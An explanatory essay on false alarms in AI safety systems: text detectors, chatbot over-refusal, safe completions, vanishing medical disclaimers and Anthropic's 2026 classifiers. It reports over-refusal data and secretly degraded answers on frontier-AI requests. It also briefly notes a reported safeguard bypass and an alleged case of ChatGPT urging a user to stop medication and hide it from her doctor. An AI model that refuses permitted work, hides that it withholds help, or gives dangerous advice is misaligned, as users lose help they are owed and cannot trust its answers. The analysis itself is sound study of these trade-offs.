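OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. It scored each text and converted the score into one of five verbal verdicts. OpenAI published how often each verdict occurred in a deliberately difficult set of English texts. The last column below adds the calculated chance that a text with that verdict came from an AI, if half of all the texts did.

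| Verdict: AI-generated? | Score | Human texts given this verdict | AI texts given this verdict | Chance that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 29% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% | 57% |
| Likely | Above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 74% |

If only the top verdict, "likely," counts as a flag, the classifier flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones. Its five verdicts suggested a finer scale than it could support. "Unlikely" and "unclear" conveyed the same information, and a text rated "very unlikely" to be AI-generated still had more than a one in four chance of being AI-generated. If AI wrote one in ten of a class's essays, only about 24% of the essays rated "likely" would be AI-written.

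OpenAI worded the verdicts cautiously and warned people not to base decisions mainly on the tool. But a teacher who saw "likely" without the table could not have known how weak the evidence was. The careful wording did not make up for poor detection, and on July 20, 2023, OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy instead of softening the verdicts further.

OpenAI later developed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in ChatGPT's choice of words that software could recognize. In August 2024 it said that the method was highly accurate against some kinds of tampering but easy to defeat by having another model rewrite the text. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language, and it had not released the method. That worry resembles the photographers' complaint, since the software would correctly detect that a writer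 had used ChatGPT but readers might draw the wrong conclusion about the writer.

Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI detector in April 2023. The detector reports the percentage of a document's text that it classifies as AI-written. Turnitin said the false positive rate was below 1% for documents that score 20% or more, and accepted that it would miss about 15% of AI-written text to keep the rate that low. It found that false alarms were more common at lower scores, and soon began marking those scores with an asterisk. In July 2024 it stopped showing scores from 1% to 19%. Instructors see only the asterisk, with no highlighted passages.

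Meta changed every label to the vaguer "AI info" because some were wrong, whereas Turnitin replaced only the scores it trusted least with an asterisk. A Turnitin score of 80% still means what it did before. The asterisk is vague, though, and a suspicious teacher might still hold it against a student.

By April 2024 Turnitin had checked more than 200 million papers and scored about 22 million of them as at least 20% AI-written. If its stated error rate is right, fewer than 2 million of those flags were false alarms, or less than about 9%. The precision is respectable because AI-written text is common in student work, unlike the rare harms discussed earlier. But a false flag can bring an accusation of cheating, so even this share of false alarms could lead to many wrongful accusations.

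Some universities have decided that even a small error rate is too high. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, after calculating that a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted the year before. Curtin University in Australia chose to switch it off from January 2026.

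## From refusal to partial answer in chatbots

When a chatbot declines a harmless request, it raises a false alarm that researchers call over-refusal. Instagram can only label or remove pictures that other people made, but a chatbot's developer can train the model to answer part of a question instead of refusing. OpenAI did this in 2025, the same year it removed some of ChatGPT's warnings and promised to relax its mental-health restrictions.

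### Why models refuse harmless requests

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. These pairs don't identify what makes each request harmful, so the model can learn to react to the wording. It might then refuse to answer "How to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program, because of the word "kill".

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Both rates rose as training went on, much as they would if a deployer kept lowering a detector's threshold.

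The researchers explain this with a rule about how training on one request affects another. If training makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request *x*, its probability of refusing some other request *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity *K* between the two:

change in *P*(refusal | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

*K* is high when adjusting the model's parameters for one request also changes its output for another. *K* was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes at the start and stayed high, so the training made the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes too, without teaching it to tell them apart. For a while, one model even had about a 10% probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

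The refusals may add to the problem because they are so repetitive. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of safety training data, only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general training data. A model can memorize "I'm sorry, but" and produce it whenever a request looks vaguely familiar. One small model refused to help a user who asked how to "smash" an exam.

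### Counting both kinds of mistake

XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) were the first widely used tests of over-refusal. Both contain harmless prompts that sound unsafe. XSTest has 250 of these, written by hand, along with unsafe prompts of similar structure. But a model can get a perfect score on harmless prompts by answering everything, and on harmful ones by refusing everything.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measured both errors in 21 models whose weights anyone can download. They collected more than 7.1 million answers to four sets of prompts and had two other language models classify each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

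| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

The first column of figures gives the false positive rate and the second gives the miss rate. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models (*r* = −0.03). If the models were equally good at recognizing harm and differed only in caution, those that refused more harmless prompts would have answered fewer harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both errors than Llama-3-8B, so most of Llama's false refusals were not necessary for its level of safety.

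The wording of the prompts again seems to explain many of the errors. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that an answer might seem discriminatory. In a test about hate speech, its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

These percentages overstate how often people meet a false refusal, because the prompts are meant to provoke one. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 2.80% of a set based on Wikipedia. False refusals could still easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and 1% of the rest resemble the prompts in OR-Bench. Llama-3-8B would refuse about 1,100 of those, so more than nine in ten of its refusals would be wrong even if it refused every harmful request.

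The two judging models agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about which answers were unsafe. Misses are therefore harder to count than false alarms, even in a laboratory. The audit covered only open models, and the ones it names date from early 2025 or earlier, so its figures don't describe the closed models most people use.

### The orange boxes

In February 2025, OpenAI removed most of the orange warning boxes that ChatGPT attached to messages that might break OpenAI's rules. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT*, users had reported boxes on conversations about depression, erotica and fictional brutality. Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on the model's behavior, said the aim was to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials".

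Mashable's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the change altered how OpenAI communicated its policies but did not affect the model's answers, and that some violations would still trigger a warning. By that account, OpenAI removed warnings without improving how it judged which content violated its policies.

The boxes had told users when OpenAI's software flagged a particular message as a possible violation. Without them, users could no longer tell what the software would flag. If it kept flagging messages in the background, users could no longer see when it wrongly flagged a harmless one, though they were best placed to spot such mistakes. Users who were close to breaking a rule also lost an early warning. How much that loss matters depends on how often the boxes were right, and the reported examples suggest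 that many were wrong.

Romaniuk and a colleague also asked the public for examples of needless refusals, a sensible way to find false alarms but not misses.

Complaints about false alarms may not have been the only reason for the change. Allies of President Trump had accused ChatGPT of political bias, and in the same week OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. heise's *Model Specs* reports that the revision promised "intellectual freedom" and fewer "arbitrary restrictions".

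### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to give "safe completions", answers that help as much as possible without including anything the rules forbid. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and the problem it addresses.

The older model o3 answered or refused mainly according to the user's apparent intent. When a user asked in technical language for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small firework charge from 25 meters away, o3 gave full details. When the researchers asked for the same information in plainer words that sounded more suspicious, it replied only that it couldn't help. This approach would refuse a hobbyist who wrote bluntly and help a bomb-maker who used technical terms.

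OpenAI first trained the new model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that omits dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. It then had the model practice, with two other models scoring each response from 0 to 1. One scored helpfulness (*h*) and the other safety (*s*), and the reward was their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores for a doubtful request show what this encourages:

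| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General answer without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A bare refusal is perfectly safe but gets almost no reward, so the model learns to say something useful where it can. Useful warnings, safer alternatives and well-explained refusals also count as helpful.

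The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose slightly for harmless and unclear requests, and by more than a point for malicious ones. GPT-5 also gave safer answers than o3, by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and 10 on malicious ones, although the models differed in many other ways.

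GPT-5's mistakes tended to be less serious than o3's. Of its unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. People who compared answers about illegal activity without knowing which model wrote them rated 90% of GPT-5's as safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

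This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for removing the orange boxes, but it is weaker evidence about false alarms than it may appear. The scale gave a bare refusal the lowest score, so replacing refusals with polite advice was bound to raise the average. The largest gain came on malicious requests, where refusing was correct. OpenAI also changed the rule on illegal activity. The old rule required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model considers whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so some refusals disappeared because OpenAI now allows the answer.

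The new approach is also stricter in some cases. GPT-5 declined to give the firework figures that o3 had supplied, and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead. If the user is a professional who means no harm, this is a new false alarm, though milder than a flat refusal.

In that example, which OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* also presents to the public, GPT-5 listed the details it was withholding. The formula doesn't guarantee that it always will. A general answer can be safe and fairly helpful without mentioning that anything is missing, and disclosure raises the reward only if the model that scores helpfulness scores answers higher for it. Someone who asks how thieves steal cars and gets a broad overview may not know whether the model withheld details or had none to add, whereas after a flat refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

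The human ratings are not enough to determine how often this happens, because reviewers saw two answers side by side and could notice what one left out. A ChatGPT user normally sees only one answer.

### Training against false refusals

Several research groups have tried to reduce false refusals by changing how models are trained. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in the training data into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help", and the explanation that follows, then trained the same model on different parts. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The harmful prompts come from two test sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

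| What the training refusals contained | Harmless prompts that sound harmful (XSTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. It probably made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful prompts, since a second model, Mistral-7B, also went from answering none of the MaliciousInstruct prompts to answering 6%. The change made almost no difference on prompts designed to make the models misbehave.

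The explanation-only model also refuses less plainly. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help, but it didn't state that it would not answer. The refusal is clear enough in this case, but if the request were less obviously harmful, the user might mistake such a reply for a poor answer.

Lu and colleagues instead try to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them before teaching the model to refuse. They show the model examples of both and adjust its internal representations so that the two groups move apart. Ordinary safety training that follows should then spread refusals less to the harmless group. The researchers report fewer false refusals with little loss of safety or general ability. However, their harmless training examples were the 250 prompts from XSTest, which is also one of their five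 tests of over-refusal, so only the other four can show whether the model learned something general.

Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages the model's internal activity from concentrating in a few dominant patterns. It reduced false refusals by more than 35 percentage points, and the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts. But the false refusal rates were strangely high to begin with. A model trained without any safety examples refused 63% of harmless prompts, and one trained with 40% safety examples refused 84%. A 35-point cut from 84% would still leave the model refusing about half of harmless prompts.

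Each of these methods improved the detector to some extent, so softening the response isn't the only way to deal with false alarms. The experiments used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, though, and it's uncertain how much the methods would add to the more elaborate training of a commercial chatbot.

### Looser for adults, tighter for teenagers

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave false alarms as a reason for loosening ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, and acknowledged that this made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental-health problems, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He also promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults that December, as part of treating "adult users like adults".

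OpenAI's own estimate of the base rate supports the first argument, since it implies that a restriction on every conversation would affect about 2,000 messages for each one that contained signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI was already using a more selective approach. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes software that sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to models better suited to handle them. But Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) reports that some users worried that OpenAI was switching them to another model "without consent or notification".

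Business reasons probably mattered too, at least for the erotica. Nolan describes strong demand for romantic chatbots, which rivals already offered. Altman defended the plan by comparing it to age limits on films and said OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

Enforcing an age limit requires identifying which users are adults. OpenAI relied on software that predicts a user's age, which had an error rate of about 10% in internal tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Suppose that 10 of every 100 users are minors and the software misclassifies a tenth of each group. It would class one minor as an adult and nine adults as minors, so half of the 18 people classed as minors would be adults. OpenAI's policy of treating users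 as under 18 when their age is uncertain would add more adults to that group.

OpenAI postponed the erotic mode twice and shelved it in March 2026. Advisers feared unhealthy attachments, investors saw little to gain, and engineers struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the output. By then, at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one of them, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim that OpenAI loosened its handling of self-harm months before their son died, replacing refusals with attempts to comfort and engage him (Jungco (2025), in *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*). If that is true, replacing refusals with a softer response did grave harm in that case.

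OpenAI has instead tightened its restrictions for teenagers. In August 2026 it began placing every user it identified as under 18 in a stricter version of ChatGPT, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it and found failures in five areas (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). On October 30 OpenAI announced narrower answers for teenagers about weapons and security systems. The limits apply even when a question "appears harmless" (Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangerous requests. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers will also get the narrower answers.

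### The vanishing medical disclaimer

Chatbots used to remind people fairly often that they are not doctors, but by 2025 they rarely did. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the answers for disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

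Other studies have found far more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study on low back pain, found them in 82.8% of answers to text questions, including every answer from ChatGPT 5, but in only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays.

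Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers prompt the chatbots. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* found that GPT-4o urged caution in 1.3% of its answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, under one style of prompt and in around 70% under another. Studies also define disclaimers differently. Sharma and colleagues' figures are therefore good evidence that disclaimers declined on their questions, but not that disclaimers have almost disappeared everywhere.

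False alarms may have caused the decline. A disclaimer on a sound answer is a kind of false alarm, and there is some evidence that disclaimers were poor alarms. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested two chatbots on ten invented eye emergencies. It found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

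In the back-pain study, several leading models put disclaimers on 84% to 100% of their text answers but on none of their answers about images, though there's no obvious reason why reading a scan should need less caution. This isn't what we'd expect if developers had been correcting false alarms, because they should then have removed disclaimers from reliable answers and kept them on risky ones.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Developers may have trusted newer models more, or trained them toward the confident, uncluttered answers that users prefer. They may also have moved the legal warning from the answers to the terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid using its services for tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, and a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* thinks the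 aim is to shift responsibility to users. A warning in the terms may protect the company, but patients are unlikely to see it. None of this evidence shows why developers trained their models as they did, so the role of false alarms remains a guess.

*Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in October 2026 by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died after apparent seizures. The parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop her seizure medication quickly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. A standard reminder to consult a doctor might not have changed the outcome, but it would have contradicted the alleged advice.

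### Better judgment or a less legible boundary

On one view, these changes show that chatbots now judge requests better. A model that responds according to what its answer would enable can treat two versions of the same question alike, and can help a student with the chemistry of fireworks without designing a detonator. The results for safe completions and the training research both support this view, since they show fewer unhelpful answers at a similar level of safety.

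The less favorable view is that people can no longer see where the limits are. An orange box, a flat refusal and a disclaimer are crude, but users can recognize them, argue with them and report them. This view fits the removed boxes and the missing disclaimers better, because there is no sign that better detection replaced either. Both views can be right about safe completions, because the model's omissions may be more sensible even as users learn less about them.

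Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to measure. If a model gives a vague answer to a harmless question instead of refusing, a test that counts only refusals records an improvement. Kim and Kim guarded against this by having their judge look for "pseudo-compliance", meaning partial refusals and overly cautious replies. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the line between a refusal and a heavily hedged answer depends on the judge.

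A direct test would show people one partial answer at a time and ask whether the model had withheld anything. If most people could tell, safe completions would have kept the useful part of a refusal, which is letting users know that something was withheld. Developers can also make caution visible outside the answer, as OpenAI does with its "Reduce sensitive content" setting, which is on by default for teenagers. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* lists the topics the setting affects, including graphic violence and unhealthy dieting, so users can at least see which subjects may get a more guarded answer.

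## Classifiers in front of AI models: fallbacks, hidden limits and retuning

Developers train chatbots to decide when to answer and when to refuse. Some also add a separate classifier that checks each exchange and can stop the model from answering. The deployer can retune this classifier without retraining the model, and can choose what happens when it flags an exchange. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, changed both the tuning and what happens after a flag several times in 2026, and explained its reasons in unusual detail.

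### How the screening works

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude should help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In the original version, one classifier checked what the user wrote and another checked Claude's answer.

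In Anthropic's tests, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The 2026 version first checks every exchange with a probe, which uses little computation to detect signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. If the probe detects any, a more powerful classifier examines the request and the answer together. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they only send an exchange to the second check. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic put the extra computation at about 1%. Testers found only one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts, so the lower rate of refusals of harmless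 queries does not seem to have come from letting more harm through.

In the example of a million messages with 100 harmful ones, a false positive rate of 0.38% would produce about 3,800 false alarms, and a rate of 0.05% about 500. If both versions caught 95 of the harmful messages, precision would rise from 2.4% to 16%. Most blocks would still be mistakes, but only one harmless message in 2,000 would be blocked. Anthropic achieved these rates with classifiers for a narrow subject, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that covers everyday programming or medicine could mistake many more harmless requests for harmful ones.

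### The complaints about Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 came with a stricter classifier for violations of Anthropic's usage policy. In April 2026, programmers used the GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to report more than 30 mistaken blocks, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. They reported blocks on ordinary software development, structural biology, teaching material about cybersecurity and prompts in Russian.

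A developer can infer little about a classifier's false positive rate from 30 user reports. If users send 6 million harmless requests, the classifier blocks 0.05% of them, and users report 1% of those blocks, the developer receives 30 reports. A classifier with ten times the false positive rate would produce the same number from 600,000 harmless requests. Reports can also increase because more people use the tool or because a news story prompts complaints, and some of the reported requests may have broken the rules.

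The contents of the reports are more useful than their number. If the classifier blocked harmless prompts because they were in Russian, it was reacting to the language instead of the request. Another complaint was that the system ignored exemptions Anthropic had approved for cybersecurity work. A more accurate classifier wouldn't necessarily fix that, because the problem was that the system didn't recognize who had permission.

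The company that makes Cursor, a code editor that passes requests to Claude and other models, could judge the filters better than any single user. In a thread on its forum, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply that appears to come from the company confirmed "a lot of false positives on legit code" and described the filters as noticeably stricter than in Opus 4.6. But the reply gave no rate, and the company had an interest in saying the fault was not its own.

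### Fable 5 and its safety margin

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of vetted organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers).

When one of these classifiers fired in Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app notified the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety document for the two models, explains that programmers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a stated reason unless they had turned on the fallback.

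Anthropic argued at the launch that a fallback is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The company wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8 and planned to narrow the classifier later.

Anthropic also gave the cybersecurity classifier a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. A safety margin consists of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that the classifier is supposed to distinguish:

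| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
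| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying old ones | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk category. The list makes the policy much clearer than a notice alone could, but it also shows that Anthropic and its users may count false alarms differently. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on something outside the classifier's intended scope. If a security consultant asks for help testing a client's network with the client's permission, the request is harmless but within scope, so Anthropic would count the block as correct.

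Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the 5% includes correct flags. The average also does not show which users were affected. If 4% of sessions belonged to biologists and security specialists who triggered a fallback every time, everyone else could have used Fable 5 without seeing one.

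### The limits users could not see

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier (the most advanced) AI models differently. Fable 5 would answer them itself, but deliberately less well and without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage in the original system card that disclosed this. To weaken the answers, Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

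AI researchers and developers protested within hours. Some had no great objection to classifiers themselves. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that the visible filters looked "quite sensitive" but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. He considered the hidden limits much more damaging.

Anthropic apologized the next day and announced that flagged requests about frontier AI would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. Its explanation, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, was partly about false alarms. Anthropic argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly",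 which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

A notice that the classifier has fired shows users roughly where the boundary lies, including those who want to get past it. Anthropic therefore needs a safety margin around a visible boundary, and the margin catches harmless requests. If the boundary is hidden, Anthropic can draw it closer to the harmful requests. It avoided these false alarms by withholding the most basic information a flag can give, which is that the classifier had fired.

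The hidden limits also fit the definition of dilution, since Anthropic says they let it release Fable 5 before it had built a robust visible safeguard. But they were not necessarily weak, because a secretly degraded answer can do more damage than an open refusal. A user who doesn't know that the answer is worse may build a product on it instead of trying another model, as they could after seeing a fallback notice.

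Ready runs a small travel app and trained the AI models it uses. The boundary between this sort of work and frontier AI research isn't clear. When Claude gives bad advice about one of these models, Ready can't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden limit affected the answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 gives a bad answer 5% of the time through ordinary error and always gives one when the hidden limit applies. If the limit affects 0.03% of someone's requests, it accounts for only about 0.6% of their bad answers. If they work close to the boundary and it affects 5% of their requests, it accounts for about half. A low average rate therefore gives little reassurance to the people most likely to be flagged.

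Hiding the limits would also have made mistakes harder to report and correct. Outsiders couldn't check whether false positives were really rare, and Anthropic gave no figure. When it made the safeguards visible, it warned that users "may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers. The change may have increased the number of errors, but users could now recognize and report them.

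False alarms help explain why Anthropic hid the limits, but not why it wanted them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company cited national security and its ban on using Claude to create competing AI systems. For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Fable 5 to improve their chips. In the system card, Anthropic was also concerned about speeding up AI development by companies with weaker safeguards. Critics suspected that it mainly wanted to hold back its competitors.

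OpenAI drew a similar but milder complaint for switching ChatGPT users to other models in 2025 without telling them. A false alarm there would not necessarily make the answer worse, whereas Anthropic's hidden limits were meant to do so. But users in both cases had reason to want a notice, because without one they could not tell whether they were affected.

### A reported bypass and a stricter classifier

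Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

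According to Anthropic, the bypass had only led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had worked only on requests within the safety margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it reports that government testers also judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

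If Anthropic was right, programmers had to put up with more false alarms so that it could block something fairly harmless. The decision still made sense for the company, because the miss had just helped keep Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, and preventing another suspension mattered more to it than avoiding many unnecessary fallbacks.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating depends on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools would get the lowest rating regardless of the other factors. If governments accepted a scale like this, a minor miss might be less likely to cause a large increase in false alarms.

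### Retraining the biology classifier

On August 7, Anthropic made the biology classifier less likely to fire. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and trained the classifier on new examples. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could then ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions.

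This was an attempt at better detection. The fallback had let Anthropic release the model while work on the classifier continued. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In this case, the milder action gave Anthropic time to improve detection instead of replacing that work. Users could see each fallback and complain, which probably helped by giving Anthropic a reason to finish the improvements.

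By August the fallback had improved too, because flagged biology requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* credits that model with addressing complaints about Fable 5's frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions. With a better fallback model, users lose less from each false alarm even if the classifier stays the same.

The 85% figure does not show how much the classifier improved. Suppose 1,000 biology requests used to fall back and 10 were dangerous. After an 85% cut, 150 requests fall back. If all 10 dangerous ones are still among them, precision has risen from 1% to 6.7% with no loss of protection. If only 5 are, precision has still risen to 3.3% and most users are just as pleased, but half of the dangerous requests now reach Fable 5.

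A miss rate would distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic did not give one in the announcement. It had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve good or bad ends. Its other statements about misses during the summer were sometimes more precise:

| Date in 2026 | Safeguard | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Cybersecurity | Flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a test of exploiting software |
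| June 30 | Cybersecurity | Blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Biology | Would "still generally trigger" |
| September 1 | Cybersecurity | No evidence of a bypass of critical severity |

The June 9 hit rate was 99.3%, but the test tasks were openly about exploiting software. The classifiers fired after an average of 27 turns, so some work could happen before the block. The 99% reported on June 30 applies only to one technique. Neither figure measures how often the classifiers miss harmful requests in ordinary use, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows about every request that gets through.

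For biology, Anthropic could at least test the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests and publish both results. It published a similar figure for the original Constitutional Classifiers, reporting that 4.4% of attempts still succeeded. An overall rate need not reveal which requests the classifier missed.

### Fable 5.1 and looser rules

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and announced that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. In the same announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company also described the reduction as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These are different measures, since interventions include correct blocks.

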